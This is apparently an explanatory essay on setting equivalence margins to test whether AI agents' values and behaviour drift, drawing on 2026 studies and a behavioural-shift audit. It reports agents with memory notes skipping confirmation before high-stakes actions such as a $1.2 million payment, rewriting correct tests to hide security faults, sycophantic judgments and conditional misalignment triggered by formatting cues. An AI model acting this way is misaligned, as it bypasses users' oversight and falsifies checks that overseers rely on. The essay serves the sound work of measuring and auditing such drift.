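None of this overturns the contrast, since a few points of error cannot turn a 20-point gap into a 1-point gap. It is much less certain how far the result extends beyond these models, which have 8 to 9 billion parameters and drifted because they were trained on data chosen to cause drift. An agent whose notes slowly change over a month of work may behave quite differently. Kaplan names larger models as the most pressing open question.

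Reasoning does not always make models safer, either. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models of various sizes with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the mid-sized models safer but increased risk in the smallest model and the largest (235 billion parameters), so a developer cannot assume that either setting is the cautious one to test.

### Other settings that hide drift

Settings other than reasoning can also hide a change. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary chat and computer code with security flaws. On eight standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which resembled the training data, the rates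 rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. An equivalence test on the ordinary questions would have passed with almost any margin, and collecting more answers to them would have strengthened the false impression that the model's values had stayed stable.

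One of Kaplan's null results is closer to the situation of an agent with memory. Kaplan placed 100 earlier medical exchanges in the model's prompt instead of training it, and wrote them as though the model had given the answers. When all 100 answers were harmful, the self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its level with correct answers. But that bound excludes 55 of 790 prompts across the three traits on which the model ran out of tokens, compared with none when the examples were correct. If the missing answers would have been misaligned, the real drift could exceed 2.5 points. Kaplan also ran this test only with reasoning on, the setting in which the 75% version had looked stable.

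## Agents given repetitive work: when is a shift in attitudes small?

Kaplan compared each result with a reference of 5 points, and a reference of 4 would have changed some of the conclusions. Choosing a margin is even harder for attitudes, because nobody knows how a one-point change on an attitude survey affects an agent's work. In an experiment published in February 2026, the same shift looks small in one unit and substantial in another.

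### Five or six rejections without a reason

Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, describe an experiment that they ran with the economist Alex Imas. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently:

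- The work was either light or grinding. In the light version, the manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the grinding version, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds, saying only that it still fell short of the rules.
- The four workers received equal pay, or unequal pay that depended on performance, on a coin flip or on a bias towards a human-operated system.
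- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Half of the agents heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Afterwards each agent rated survey statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI models.

Grinding work lowered the agents' stated belief in the system's legitimacy by 2% to 5% of the scale. The largest standardized effect, −0.6, was in Sonnet. Among the legitimacy questions, agreement that society needs radical restructuring changed the most. Sonnet, unlike the other two models, also became more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality and more inclined to think that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.

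In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen found no big differences according to pay or treatment. This is a claim of stability, and the experiment was large enough to test it, with about 1,840 sessions for each kind of manager. If scores within a model have a standard deviation of 0.5 points (an assumed figure), the 90% interval for the effect of the manager's tone would extend about 0.03 points on either side of the estimate. The paper does not report this interval, so readers cannot tell which effect sizes the data rule out.

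In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents also wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents received these notes before doing light work. Agents given notes from grinding work again expressed more radical attitudes on average, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. Hall and Nguyen call this result preliminary. A study of that size could not have shown stability to within 0.2 standard deviations. That would take 429 sessions in each group, even if attitudes had not changed at all.

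Hall and Nguyen also caution that some agents wrote as though they knew they were in a study, and that the agents may have been playing a frustrated worker. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) reports that the results were awaiting publication and that Hall was running follow-ups under more controlled conditions.

### Points and standard deviations

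A scale from 1 to 7 is six points long, so the reported shifts amount to roughly 0.12 to 0.30 points in the survey's raw units. The average would shift by 0.30 points if three in ten agents rated every statement one point lower and the rest did not change.

The standardized effect, Cohen's *d*, divides the raw difference by the spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average after grinding work − average after light work) / standard deviation

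If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.6 means that the average agent after grinding work has less faith in the system than about 73% of agents after light work. So *d* measures how well the two groups separate, not how far their opinions moved. Two groups that barely differ on the scale can separate clearly if the scores within each group lie close together.

That seems to be what happened here. The post gives no standard deviations, but if Sonnet's shift was between 0.12 and 0.30 points, a *d* of −0.6 implies a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.5. Sessions with one model start from the same weights and nearly the same instructions, so their answers vary little. If the answers of a human workforce had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same 0.30-point shift would give a *d* of only −0.2.

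Hall and Nguyen describe the raw differences as "not large" but the standardized ones as "quite meaningful", because researchers commonly call 0.6 a medium to large effect. Those labels come from research on people and are a poor guide to how much a shift matters among copies of one model, where the standard deviation may be small only because the copies resemble one another.

The standard deviation can also change for reasons unrelated to values. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, will usually make its answers vary more. Averaging several questions usually makes the score vary less. If four questions each have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5. A 0.30-point shift on every question is then a *d* of 0.3 for one question and 0.6 for the average. Hall and Nguyen's legitimacy score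 is an index of several questions.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a study of puzzles that require many exact steps, gives an extreme example of how *d* depends on whether it is calculated from run averages or individual puzzles. On the harder puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy was 28% when it reasoned unaided and 90% when it could call a program that solves them. The standard deviation between repeated runs was less than 2 points, so *d* is about 40 when calculated from the run averages. It is about 1.6 when calculated from individual puzzles, because each result is simply solved or unsolved and so varies much more. Guo and colleagues report run-level values above 30 for every model and warn readers not to interpret them as ordinary effect sizes.

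Standardized units are still useful for combining surveys that use different scales, but they are less suitable for setting an equivalence margin, as a calculation with Sonnet's result shows.

### One shift under three margins

Suppose that Sonnet's shift was −0.30 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1,100 sessions for each kind of work. The post reports none of these figures, but they are consistent with those it does report. Sonnet accounted for three of the five runs, which would give it about 1,100 sessions per kind of work if all the runs were equally large. With these figures, the standard error is 0.021 and the 90% interval runs from about −0.34 to −0.26.

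The last column of the table shows the interval for the same shift and number of sessions but an assumed standard deviation of 1.5. It runs from about −0.41 to −0.19.

| Margin | Standard deviation 0.5 (assumed) | Standard deviation 1.5 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Within the margin | Within the margin |
| 0.5 standard deviations | Margin is 0.25 points: shift is larger | Margin is 0.75 points: within the margin |
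| 0.2 standard deviations | Margin is 0.10 points: shift is larger | Margin is 0.30 points: inconclusive |

With the smaller spread, the same data show that the shift was too small to matter if the margin is half a point, but large enough to matter if the margin is half a standard deviation. In the second case, even the 95% interval lies entirely beyond the margin of −0.25. More sessions would only make both conclusions firmer.

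A developer could also turn the table's failure at half a standard deviation into a pass by making the agent's attitudes more erratic, since tripling the standard deviation triples the margin. Most people would consider an agent with the same average shift and more erratic attitudes to be worse. A developer who wants a standardized margin should therefore estimate the standard deviation from baseline data, convert the margin into points and keep it fixed.

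### Margins borrowed from custom or from the data

The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose the smallest effect of interest. The simplest is to follow convention, as makers of generic drugs do with the 80% to 125% rule. Researchers cannot tailor an established margin to their results, and readers can compare studies that use it. But a convention depends on a judgment that may be poor or may not apply elsewhere. Five points seems to be becoming a convention in AI research. Kaplan used it for the share of aligned answers and Guo and colleagues used it for accuracy on puzzles, although there is no reason the same margin should suit both.

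*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) also uses a margin of five points. Forty-seven people rated how closely answers from ten AI products matched experts' reference answers. "Drift" in the title means distance from the reference answer, not change over time. Eight products deviated from the references by 78% to 81%, and the other two by 47% and 49%. Aledhari and colleagues justified the 5-point margin by the far larger gap between these two groups, and also tried margins of 3 and 7 points.

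If an agent's share of aligned answers falls from 80% to 75%, it gives a quarter more misaligned answers, even if another agent scores 50%. A 5-point gap is therefore not harmless just because a 30-point gap exists. The larger gap helps us judge the smaller one only if we know what the larger gap leads to and have reason to think that a fraction of it does little damage.

The paper reports that all 28 pairs among the eight similar products passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin that treats the two products' scores as unrelated. The published confidence intervals do not support this for the most distant pairs. Llama and Qwen differ by 2.9 points, and such a test gives a 90% interval reaching about 6.6. But all the products answered the same 62 questions, and the eight products' scores are correlated at around 0.9. A paired comparison that accounts for this lowers the upper end to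 about 4.2, which is within the margin. The conclusion is probably right, but it depends on a paired test rather than the one the paper names.

Another common choice is to set the margin as a fraction of the standard deviation, such as a half or a fifth. This is convenient for a new measure because it doesn't require knowing what a point on the scale means, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a difference matters. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, used this rule only as a check. They asked 11 listeners to rate, from 1 to 5, how well two AI models adjusted a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests. They set a margin of 0.25 points and noted that it was stricter than half a standard deviation, which they put at 0.44.

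The two models differed by 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so they passed. Whether they would also pass with a margin of a fifth of a standard deviation depends on which standard deviation is used. The 0.44 was based on a standard deviation of 0.88, which matches the variation that remains after removing differences between listeners and between requests. A fifth of that is 0.18, and the models fail. With those differences included, the standard deviation is about 1.15, a fifth of it is just over 0.229, and the models pass by less than a thousandth of a point. A rule can therefore seem precise without specifying which standard deviation to use. The quarter-point margin is stricter than a lenient rule, but that doesn't show that listeners would be indifferent to a difference of that size.

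Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale before testing, because 3 points was about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between raters. The second reason confuses single ratings with averages. Two raters may differ by 10 points on one passage, but those differences largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, and a 3-point change in an average can matter a great deal. In this study, less than 3 points separated the second-best translation system from the fifth-best.

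### What people notice and what a theory predicts

Medical researchers often look for the smallest change that patients notice. They ask patients whether they feel better, worse or the same after treatment, then measure how much symptom scores changed among those who felt slightly better. A margin chosen this way reflects the experience of the people affected, unlike one based on custom or standard deviations. A developer could similarly show regular users an agent's work from before and after a month of running with memory, and ask whether they would mind the change.

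This method's weakness is that harm can go unnoticed. Most patients with high blood pressure have no symptoms but would still want to know they have it. Hall and Nguyen give the example of an agent that approves or denies insurance claims. A person whose claim it denies sees only that decision and cannot tell that the agent would have approved the claim a month earlier. Gradual drift would be especially hard to notice because users might get used to each small step.

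People can also notice a difference that does not show up in a score. Kim and colleagues asked professional translators to rate Korean translations of English documents. Some translations came from a single system. Others combined sentences from several systems, so the level of politeness might change within three sentences. The average scores were 86.1 for the consistent documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones. In the paired comparison, the difference was −1.00 points, with a 90% interval from −2.05 to +0.04, well within the 3-point margin. Yet when other raters saw both versions side by side, they correctly picked the consistent one in 89 of 102 pairs.

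The side-by-side comparison, a positive control, showed that the manipulation had worked. The equivalence result therefore reflected the scoring method, which had no good way to record inconsistency. Before basing a margin on what people notice, researchers should check that the score changes when people notice a difference.

Another kind of margin comes from theory. If a theory predicts an effect of at least a certain size, a researcher can use that size as the margin, and passing the equivalence test then counts against the theory. This gives the margin a clear purpose that others can check. But theories seldom predict a number, so researchers often have to choose one for the people they disagree with.

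Guo and colleagues argue that models fail at long puzzles because they lose track of the puzzle's state. The rival explanation is that models prefer short reasoning, in which case encouraging longer reasoning should help. Guo and colleagues estimated that, if the rival explanation were right, encouragement would raise accuracy by more than 10 points and further training would raise it by at least 5, though they acknowledge that they chose these thresholds themselves. Encouragement raised accuracy by about 1 point, which passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points.

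Guo and colleagues' margin is easier to defend than their test, which used only three run averages for each condition. Because the temperature was zero, the runs differed only through small irregularities in the computers, which are a poor guide to how the result would vary with other puzzles. They therefore call the result suggestive. They could have used the puzzles, up to 5,000 for each condition, as the independent units. Even with 2,000 puzzles, a gain of 0.8 points for GPT-4o would have a standard error of about 1.4 points and would pass the equivalence test comfortably.

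### What a study can afford

Some researchers choose a margin to fit their budget, using the smallest one their sample can test with reasonable power. This acknowledges the study's limits and avoids a test that will almost certainly be inconclusive, but the margin doesn't reflect how much drift matters. With 80% power and no true drift, 1,000 sessions in each group can show stability to within 0.13 standard deviations, 100 sessions to within 0.41, and 10 sessions to within 1.3. A developer who ran 10 sessions in each group could then call an agent stable after a shift twice as large, in standardized terms, as the one that grinding work caused in Sonnet.

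When a sample can only rule out effects above a certain size, it is better to report that size as a bound than to adopt it as the equivalence margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation, reports its result this way. Given a random pair of one altered and one unaltered run, guessing would identify the altered one 50% of the time. The models' reports identified it 50.07% of the time, and the data rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points.

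Even a bound this narrow applies only to what the researchers measured. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its answers could not show whether a run had been altered. Its stated confidence, however, separated altered from unaltered runs 64.7% of the time. Similarly, an agent might give the same answers on a values survey while becoming less sure of them.

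### Which reasons would hold for values

Researchers can report the tightest bound on a shift in values, as they can for any other measure, without deciding how large a shift would matter. Every claim of stability should include this bound, but whoever decides whether to deploy the agent must still judge whether the bound is tight enough.

A theoretical prediction is the most useful basis for choosing a margin when there is a specific claim to test. Suppose a company says its memory system protects agents from the effect that Hall and Nguyen found. The smallest shift they report, about 0.12 points, is a reasonable margin for that claim, because a larger remaining shift would mean the system had failed to remove an effect of the size already observed. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.5, showing that grinding work now changes the score by less than 0.12 would take about 300 sessions with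 each kind of work if the true effect is zero, and about 860 if it is half the margin. A pass would support the company's claim about this effect, but it would not show that a shift of 0.12 is harmless.

Whether people notice a shift is also worth measuring, as long as the judges see enough of an agent's work to detect a pattern. This measure is most convincing for qualities that users experience directly, such as politeness or deference, and least convincing for decisions that affect people who never deal with the agent.

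The other reasons for calling a shift small don't apply well to agents. A threshold set as a share of the standard deviation depends on how much copies of a model vary, and one based on disagreement between raters depends on how well the raters were trained. Comparing the shift to a large gap between models might help if the worse model were known to cause harm. Otherwise, the gap only shows that bigger differences exist.

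### Are margins arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that this replaces one arbitrary number with another. The ordinary test at least compares the shift with zero, which nobody had to choose, whereas researchers can pick whatever margin suits them.

Declaring stability whenever a result is "not significant" implicitly sets a margin that depends on the size of the study. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 50 sessions in each group, any observed shift below about 0.2 points is not significant. With 1,100 sessions in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.04. If researchers don't choose a margin, it therefore depends on how many sessions their budget allowed. If they state one explicitly, readers can at least criticize it.

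Readers can also disagree about the exact margin and still reach the same conclusion. Under the assumptions used for Sonnet, anyone with a margin above 0.34 points would conclude that the shift was unimportant, and anyone with a margin below about 0.26 would conclude that it was important. Only people with margins in between need more data. If the researchers publish the interval, readers can judge the shift against their own margins.

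Evidence can help set a lower and an upper limit for the margin. The margin should be larger than the differences that appear when nothing has changed, or unchanged agents will fail the test. Kaplan's unmodified model shifted by about 3 points between two servers, so a 2-point margin would have been too small for comparing results across them. Hall and Nguyen ran Sonnet three times, and the differences between those runs would give a lower limit for their survey in the same way. The margin should also be smaller than any shift known to accompany behaviour that people would object to.

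The objection does have force when a developer chooses the margin alone, or chooses it after seeing the result. Even a threshold fixed in advance constrains researchers only if they accept a result that fails it, as Kim and colleagues show. They required the lower end of the interval for agreement between two rankings to be at least 0.667, a conventional standard. The estimate was 0.78, but the lower end was 0.54. They disclosed this and relied instead on another analysis, which grouped systems with similar scores. Their argument for this was reasonable, since the systems that changed places had nearly equal scores.

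The attitude survey has no established upper limit for a small shift. Hall and Nguyen suggest that agents which doubt the fairness of the system may be more likely to shirk or sabotage their work, and they plan to study this. Until someone measures that link, there is no good basis for calling a shift of 0.30 points small or large.

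## Agents that carry memories into new tasks: setting the margin by behaviour

A shift in an agent's stated attitudes matters mainly if it changes what the agent does. Two experiments from 2026 measured actions directly. In both, researchers gave agents memories and then tasks to which those memories did not apply.

### From deleting a file to paying $1.2 million

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that there was no need to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note to itself for later sessions. Twenty chores and six wordings of the reply gave 120 combinations for each model.

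The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never applied it in ten runs without memory, and applied it without comment in all ten runs with a note.

The main set had 200 such scenarios, half in coding and half in everyday life. In each, the details gave the agent a reason to check with the user, and acting without checking counted as unsafe. The table shows how often five of Anthropic's models acted unsafely with no memory, with a transcript of the original chore, and with their own note.

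| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note | Rise with note, in points | Widest possible 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 80 | 74 to 85 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 53 | 46 to 60 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 30 | 22 to 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% | 14 | 9 to 20 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2% | 5% | 4 | 1 to 7 |

Liang and colleagues plot their intervals without printing the limits, so the last column gives the widest interval the averages allow, given that a scenario's rate must lie between 0 and 100%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each had 24,000 runs with notes, but the precision depends mostly on the number of scenarios, which was 200.

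In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do, and kept notes on their repairs. They were then given correct tests that were failing because of a real fault, often a security fault. After ten repairs, Opus 4.7 rewrote the test to hide the fault in 77% of 600 runs, compared with 12% of 100 runs without memory. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the sixth model in the study, rose from 36% to 96%. The 600 runs used only six notes, so they provide much less evidence than 600 independent observations would.

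Memory could also push the same kind of judgment in opposite directions. After users had asked for kindness, all five Anthropic models preferred the user's weaker poem 26 to 35 points more often. Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, after users had complained that feedback was too soft.

### Why the comparison needs neutral memories

An agent given a note may behave differently from one with no memory simply because it has extra text to read. Dabas and colleagues controlled for this when they tested whether personal preferences leak into professional tasks. They ran each of their 105 scenarios with no memory, with five or six biased memories, and with the same number of neutral memories of matching length and format. In five trials per condition, they counted how many important settings moved from their no-memory value to a worse one.

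For GPT-5.4, 7% of the settings got worse with neutral memories and 50% with biased ones. If the two rates vary independently across scenarios, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval of about ±6.5 points around the 43-point difference. The independent unit is again the scenario, so running more than five trials would not make up for too few scenarios.

Part of the 7% is noise rather than an effect of neutral text. An agent sometimes picks a different setting when it repeats a task with no memory, and some of those changes will be for the worse. A null test, with a second set of runs without memory, would measure how much of the 7% is noise.

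These scenarios were also worst cases, because the researchers had revised each one over up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. When they swapped memories between scenarios, so that the memories no longer shared words with the task, GPT-5.4's 43-point difference fell to 18 points. The experiment therefore does not show how often irrelevant memories change an agent's actions in ordinary use.

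### Why a questionnaire cannot stand in for actions

Setting a margin on questionnaire scores is safe only if the scores predict actions. Developers will be tempted to do it because questionnaires are much cheaper than simulated payment runs.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested this with ten models and 47 people. All of them completed a standard 40-item questionnaire on ten values, such as security and benevolence, and then chose what to do in dilemmas taken from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The benchmark has 3,000 dilemmas, of which each person answered about 110. The correlation between how strongly participants endorsed the values and how often they chose them was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models' questionnaire scores therefore account for only about 10% of the variation in their choices.

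These figures are imprecise because each correlation compares only ten values. With ten data points, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. Averaging over ten models adds little precision because all ten made nearly identical choices. The study also compares one value with another, but a developer needs to know whether an agent's actions change when its score changes.

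Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, come closer to that question. They varied the settings and instructions of 11 models and checked whether each model's stated intentions and behaviour changed together. For sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), the correlation was 0.47 when the questions and the task were in one conversation. In separate conversations it was −0.07, so the first correlation probably arose because the model could see its own answers. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. For implicit bias, it was −0.66 in separate conversations, meaning that the more firmly a model stated that it would avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were. A developer who relied on the model's stated intentions would mistake this increase in stereotyping for an improvement.

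An agent's behaviour can also change without its description of itself changing to match. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, and the average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, and the models then partly described how they had behaved before the training. In a study of drift, such a model could give stable answers about itself after its behaviour had changed.

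Blandfort and Pawar, however, cite five studies in which stated preferences or values did predict behaviour in particular settings. A developer therefore has to check whether the specific score predicts the specific action in the kind of agent being tested.

Reading an agent's memory is not a reliable substitute for testing its behaviour either. Liang and colleagues had a model rate how broad a permission each note recorded, from 0 to 4. Agents with notes rated 2 or below acted unsafely 79% of the time, compared with 86% for agents with notes rated 4.

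### Anchoring the margin to an action

When medical researchers set a margin by asking patients whether they feel better, they use the patients' opinion as an anchor, an outside criterion for judging changes in a symptom score. *Minimal important change (MIC)*, a review of such estimates, prefers anchors to margins based on standard deviations. *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial* notes that the anchor can also be an objective result, such as reading 15 more letters on an eye chart. For an agent, the anchor can be a consequential action:

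1. Choose the action, and decide how large a change in it would be unacceptable.
2. Produce shifts of several sizes, including none, by the route that might cause drift in practice. For an agent with memory, this means varying what is in its memory.
3. Measure the value score and the action in separate sessions, so that the agent's answers cannot influence what it does next.
4. Fit the relation between the change in the score and the change in the action.
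5. Find the smallest score shift at which the action might change by the unacceptable amount, allowing for uncertainty in the fit. That shift is the margin.

Step 4 can show that the score is unsuitable. Clinical researchers often require a minimum correlation between scale and anchor. *Establishing minimally clinically important differences for the orthostatic hypotension questionnaire (OHQ)* (2025) required about 0.5, and *Psychometric validation of the Ostomy Skin Tool 2.0* (2023) dropped anchors below 0.3. Huang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.32 for language models, which would fail the first standard and barely meet the second.

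Without such a check, the scores that track behaviour worst would produce the widest margins. If a score hardly changes as the agent's actions deteriorate, those actions may change a lot even when the score doesn't shift at all, so no margin on that score is safe. If the score moves at random, the fitted line will be nearly flat, and even a huge shift in the score will seem harmless.

### A worked example

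All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer scores an agent by its share of aligned answers and decides that a rise of 2 percentage points in unchecked high-stakes actions would be unacceptable. The developer gives five groups of agents memories with different shares of notes that permit skipping confirmation, and measures both aligned answers and unchecked high-stakes actions in each group before and after adding the memories.

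| Share of permission notes | Fall in aligned answers, in points | Rise in unchecked actions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 8 | 3.5 |

If neither measure should change on average in an unchanged agent, the developer can fit a straight line through zero. Its slope is

slope = sum of (fall × rise) / sum of (fall²) = 48 / 120 = 0.40

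Each one-point fall in aligned answers therefore goes with a rise of 0.40 points in unchecked actions. A 2-point rise in unchecked actions corresponds to a fall of 2 / 0.40 = 5 points in aligned answers.

The margin should be 3.9 points rather than 5, to allow for uncertainty in the slope. The five results scatter around the line, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.053. With so few groups, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.13 standard errors above the estimate, or 0.51. If the true slope is that steep, a fall of only 2 / 0.51 = 3.9 points would bring the unacceptable rise.

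Even then, the true slope could be steeper than its upper limit, or the later equivalence test could pass an agent that has drifted too far. If each error has a 5% risk, the total risk could reach 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for each, which raises the slope's upper limit to 0.55 and lowers the margin to 3.7 points. Showing stability to within 3.7 points takes nearly twice as many observations as showing it to within 5, and the stricter error rate requires still more.

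The margin also depends on why the results scatter. A margin of 3.7 points is defensible if the scatter is sampling noise. But if some memories do more damage than others at the same score, the next kind of memory could lie well above the line, and allowing for that would reduce the margin to about 1.9 points, even at the 5% rate. Larger groups would help distinguish the two explanations because they reduce sampling noise but not real differences between memories.

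Noise in the score is a bigger problem than noise in the action, because it flattens the line. If noise made up a fifth of the variance in the measured falls, the slope would drop from 0.40 to about 0.32, and the apparent margin would grow from 5 points to more than 6. The developer should therefore measure the score precisely in the calibration study, or correct the slope for the noise.

The margin can also depend on the sizes of the groups' shifts, so most of the groups should have shifts close to the likely margin. Vach and Saxer (2024), in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*, warn that many medical margins depend on how much patients in the calibration study happened to change. Fitting a line reduces this problem but does not remove it, especially if the true relation is curved.

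This example covers only a fall in the score. The developer could base the upper margin on a different action, such as rejecting sound work or refusing harmless requests.

### How much harm is acceptable?

The 2-point limit in the example was arbitrary. A better limit starts from the harm that would follow in use:

largest acceptable rise per session = extra harmful acts tolerated / number of sessions

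Suppose a company's agents handle 10 million sessions a month and the company can tolerate at most 100 extra harmful acts a month. The margin is then 100 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 100,000 sessions. This is 0.001 percentage points, far smaller than any margin discussed so far.

The margin is easier to meet if testing concentrates on the sessions where harm is possible. If only one session in 50 gives the agent a chance to do serious damage, there are 200,000 such sessions a month, and the margin within them is one extra harmful act per 2,000 sessions, or 0.05 percentage points. The example's 2-point limit would allow 4,000 extra harmful acts in those sessions, 40 times as many as the margin allows. Fable 5's 4-point rise, the smallest in the table above, would mean about 8,000. This is not a forecast, because Liang and colleagues built their scenarios to provoke failures.

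A questionnaire cannot support a claim this strict. If the action changes by up to 0.51 points for each point of questionnaire score, a limit of 0.05 points on the action becomes a margin of 0.1 points on the score. Kaplan's unmodified model shifted by about 3 points between two servers, 30 times that margin. For rare and serious harm, the developer has to test the action itself, although a margin of 1 in 100,000 requires an enormous number of trials.

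Counting acts treats them all as equally bad. If some are worse than others, the company can replace the number of acts with a total amount of harm and divide by the number of sessions times the average harm per act. An average can still hide a disaster, because when thousands of agents share the same memory, one bad note could cause no harm for months and then thousands of harmful acts in a single day.

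### When a small shift suddenly matters

A straight-line relationship would mean that half the shift does half the damage. Dabas and colleagues tested this on 21 scenarios by changing the share of biased memories. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of degraded settings jumped from 7% with no biased memories to 88% when a quarter were biased, then hardly changed as the share increased. Each set held five or six memories, so one or two biased ones were enough to produce the jump. A straight line through zero, fitted to these results, would predict a rise of about 27 points at one-quarter, but the actual rise was 81. GPT-5.4's rate changed more gradually, reaching 31% when every memory was biased.

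Experience can have a similar effect. Opus 4.7 hid faults in 10.5% of runs after one session of repairing tests and in 70% after five. Opus 4.8 did so in 7% of runs after one session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. With only six notes at each stage, the rise and fall for Opus 4.8 may reflect which notes the model happened to write.

If there may be a threshold, the developer should test several shifts close together and set the margin no higher than the largest shift at which the action demonstrably stayed within its limit. Showing this requires a non-inferiority test on the action at each shift. Relying on a finding of "no significant change" just below the threshold would repeat the original mistake of treating a failure to detect change as evidence of stability.

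The developer should also measure drift from the original agent each time. An agent that loses 3 points a month would stay within a 3.7-point margin in every monthly comparison but be 12 points lower after four months.

### Who should set the margin

A wide margin makes stability easier to show, so a developer has a reason to want one. Basing the margin on behaviour does not remove that incentive, but it separates the decision about harm from the measurement. The people who would bear the harm, or a regulator acting for them, can decide how many extra harmful acts are tolerable without knowing any statistics. The calibration study then converts that number into a margin.

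The developer could still influence the conversion by picking an action that rarely changes, testing mild memories, or using a noisy score that flattens the line. An independent party should therefore choose the action and the memories, or at least approve them before the study begins.

Anvari et al., in *Not all effects are indispensable* (2022), argue that researchers who call an effect important or unimportant should set out their reasoning, including anything that might amplify or counteract the effect, so that others can check it. For an agent, running many sessions amplifies a small change, while a human check before each payment counteracts it. A developer who relies on human checks to justify a wider margin should show that the checks catch errors.

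Experts can also set a margin together. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for choosing the smallest effect of interest with 57 memory researchers. Most could settle on a value using the materials provided, and the team proposes a version based on consensus. A panel for AI agents would also need to include the people who lose money or go without care when an agent skips a check, since they may accept far fewer than 100 extra harmful acts a month.

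## Auditing a model for change: which side bears the burden of proof

A margin sets how much change is acceptable, but not what to conclude when the evidence is too thin to show whether a model has stayed within it. Suppose a regulator has certified a model and wants to check months later that it still behaves the same way, using only prompts and without access to its code or parameters. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a statistical audit for this situation in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Their audit starts by assuming that the model has not changed too much, whereas an equivalence test starts by assuming that it has.

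### How the audit works

The auditor sends each prompt to the certified baseline and to the current model, and a scoring program rates every answer from 0 to 1. A toxicity score of 0.3, for example, means about 30% of readers would find the text toxic. A model's behaviour distribution is the spread of scores across all the prompts the auditor might draw and all the answers the model might give.

To compare two distributions, the audit uses a small neural network that turns each score into a number, φ(score), between −½ and ½. The distance between the models is the widest gap that any such network could find:

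distance = largest value of (average φ of baseline scores − average φ of current scores)

The tolerance, ε, is the largest distance the auditor will accept. With a tolerance of zero, any change counts.

The auditor doesn't know in advance which network finds the widest gap, so the network learns as the audit goes on. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models differ. After each prompt,

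new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε

The network trains only on earlier prompts. The audit reports a change if the bettor's wealth reaches 20. If the distance is within the tolerance, the wealth cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Because this limit covers the whole audit, the auditor can check the result after every batch of prompts.

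### What the audit detected

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and saved ten versions of each along the way. They then audited each version for toxicity 48 times, with zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts each time. For Llama, the audit detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often hundreds, for versions that had changed more.

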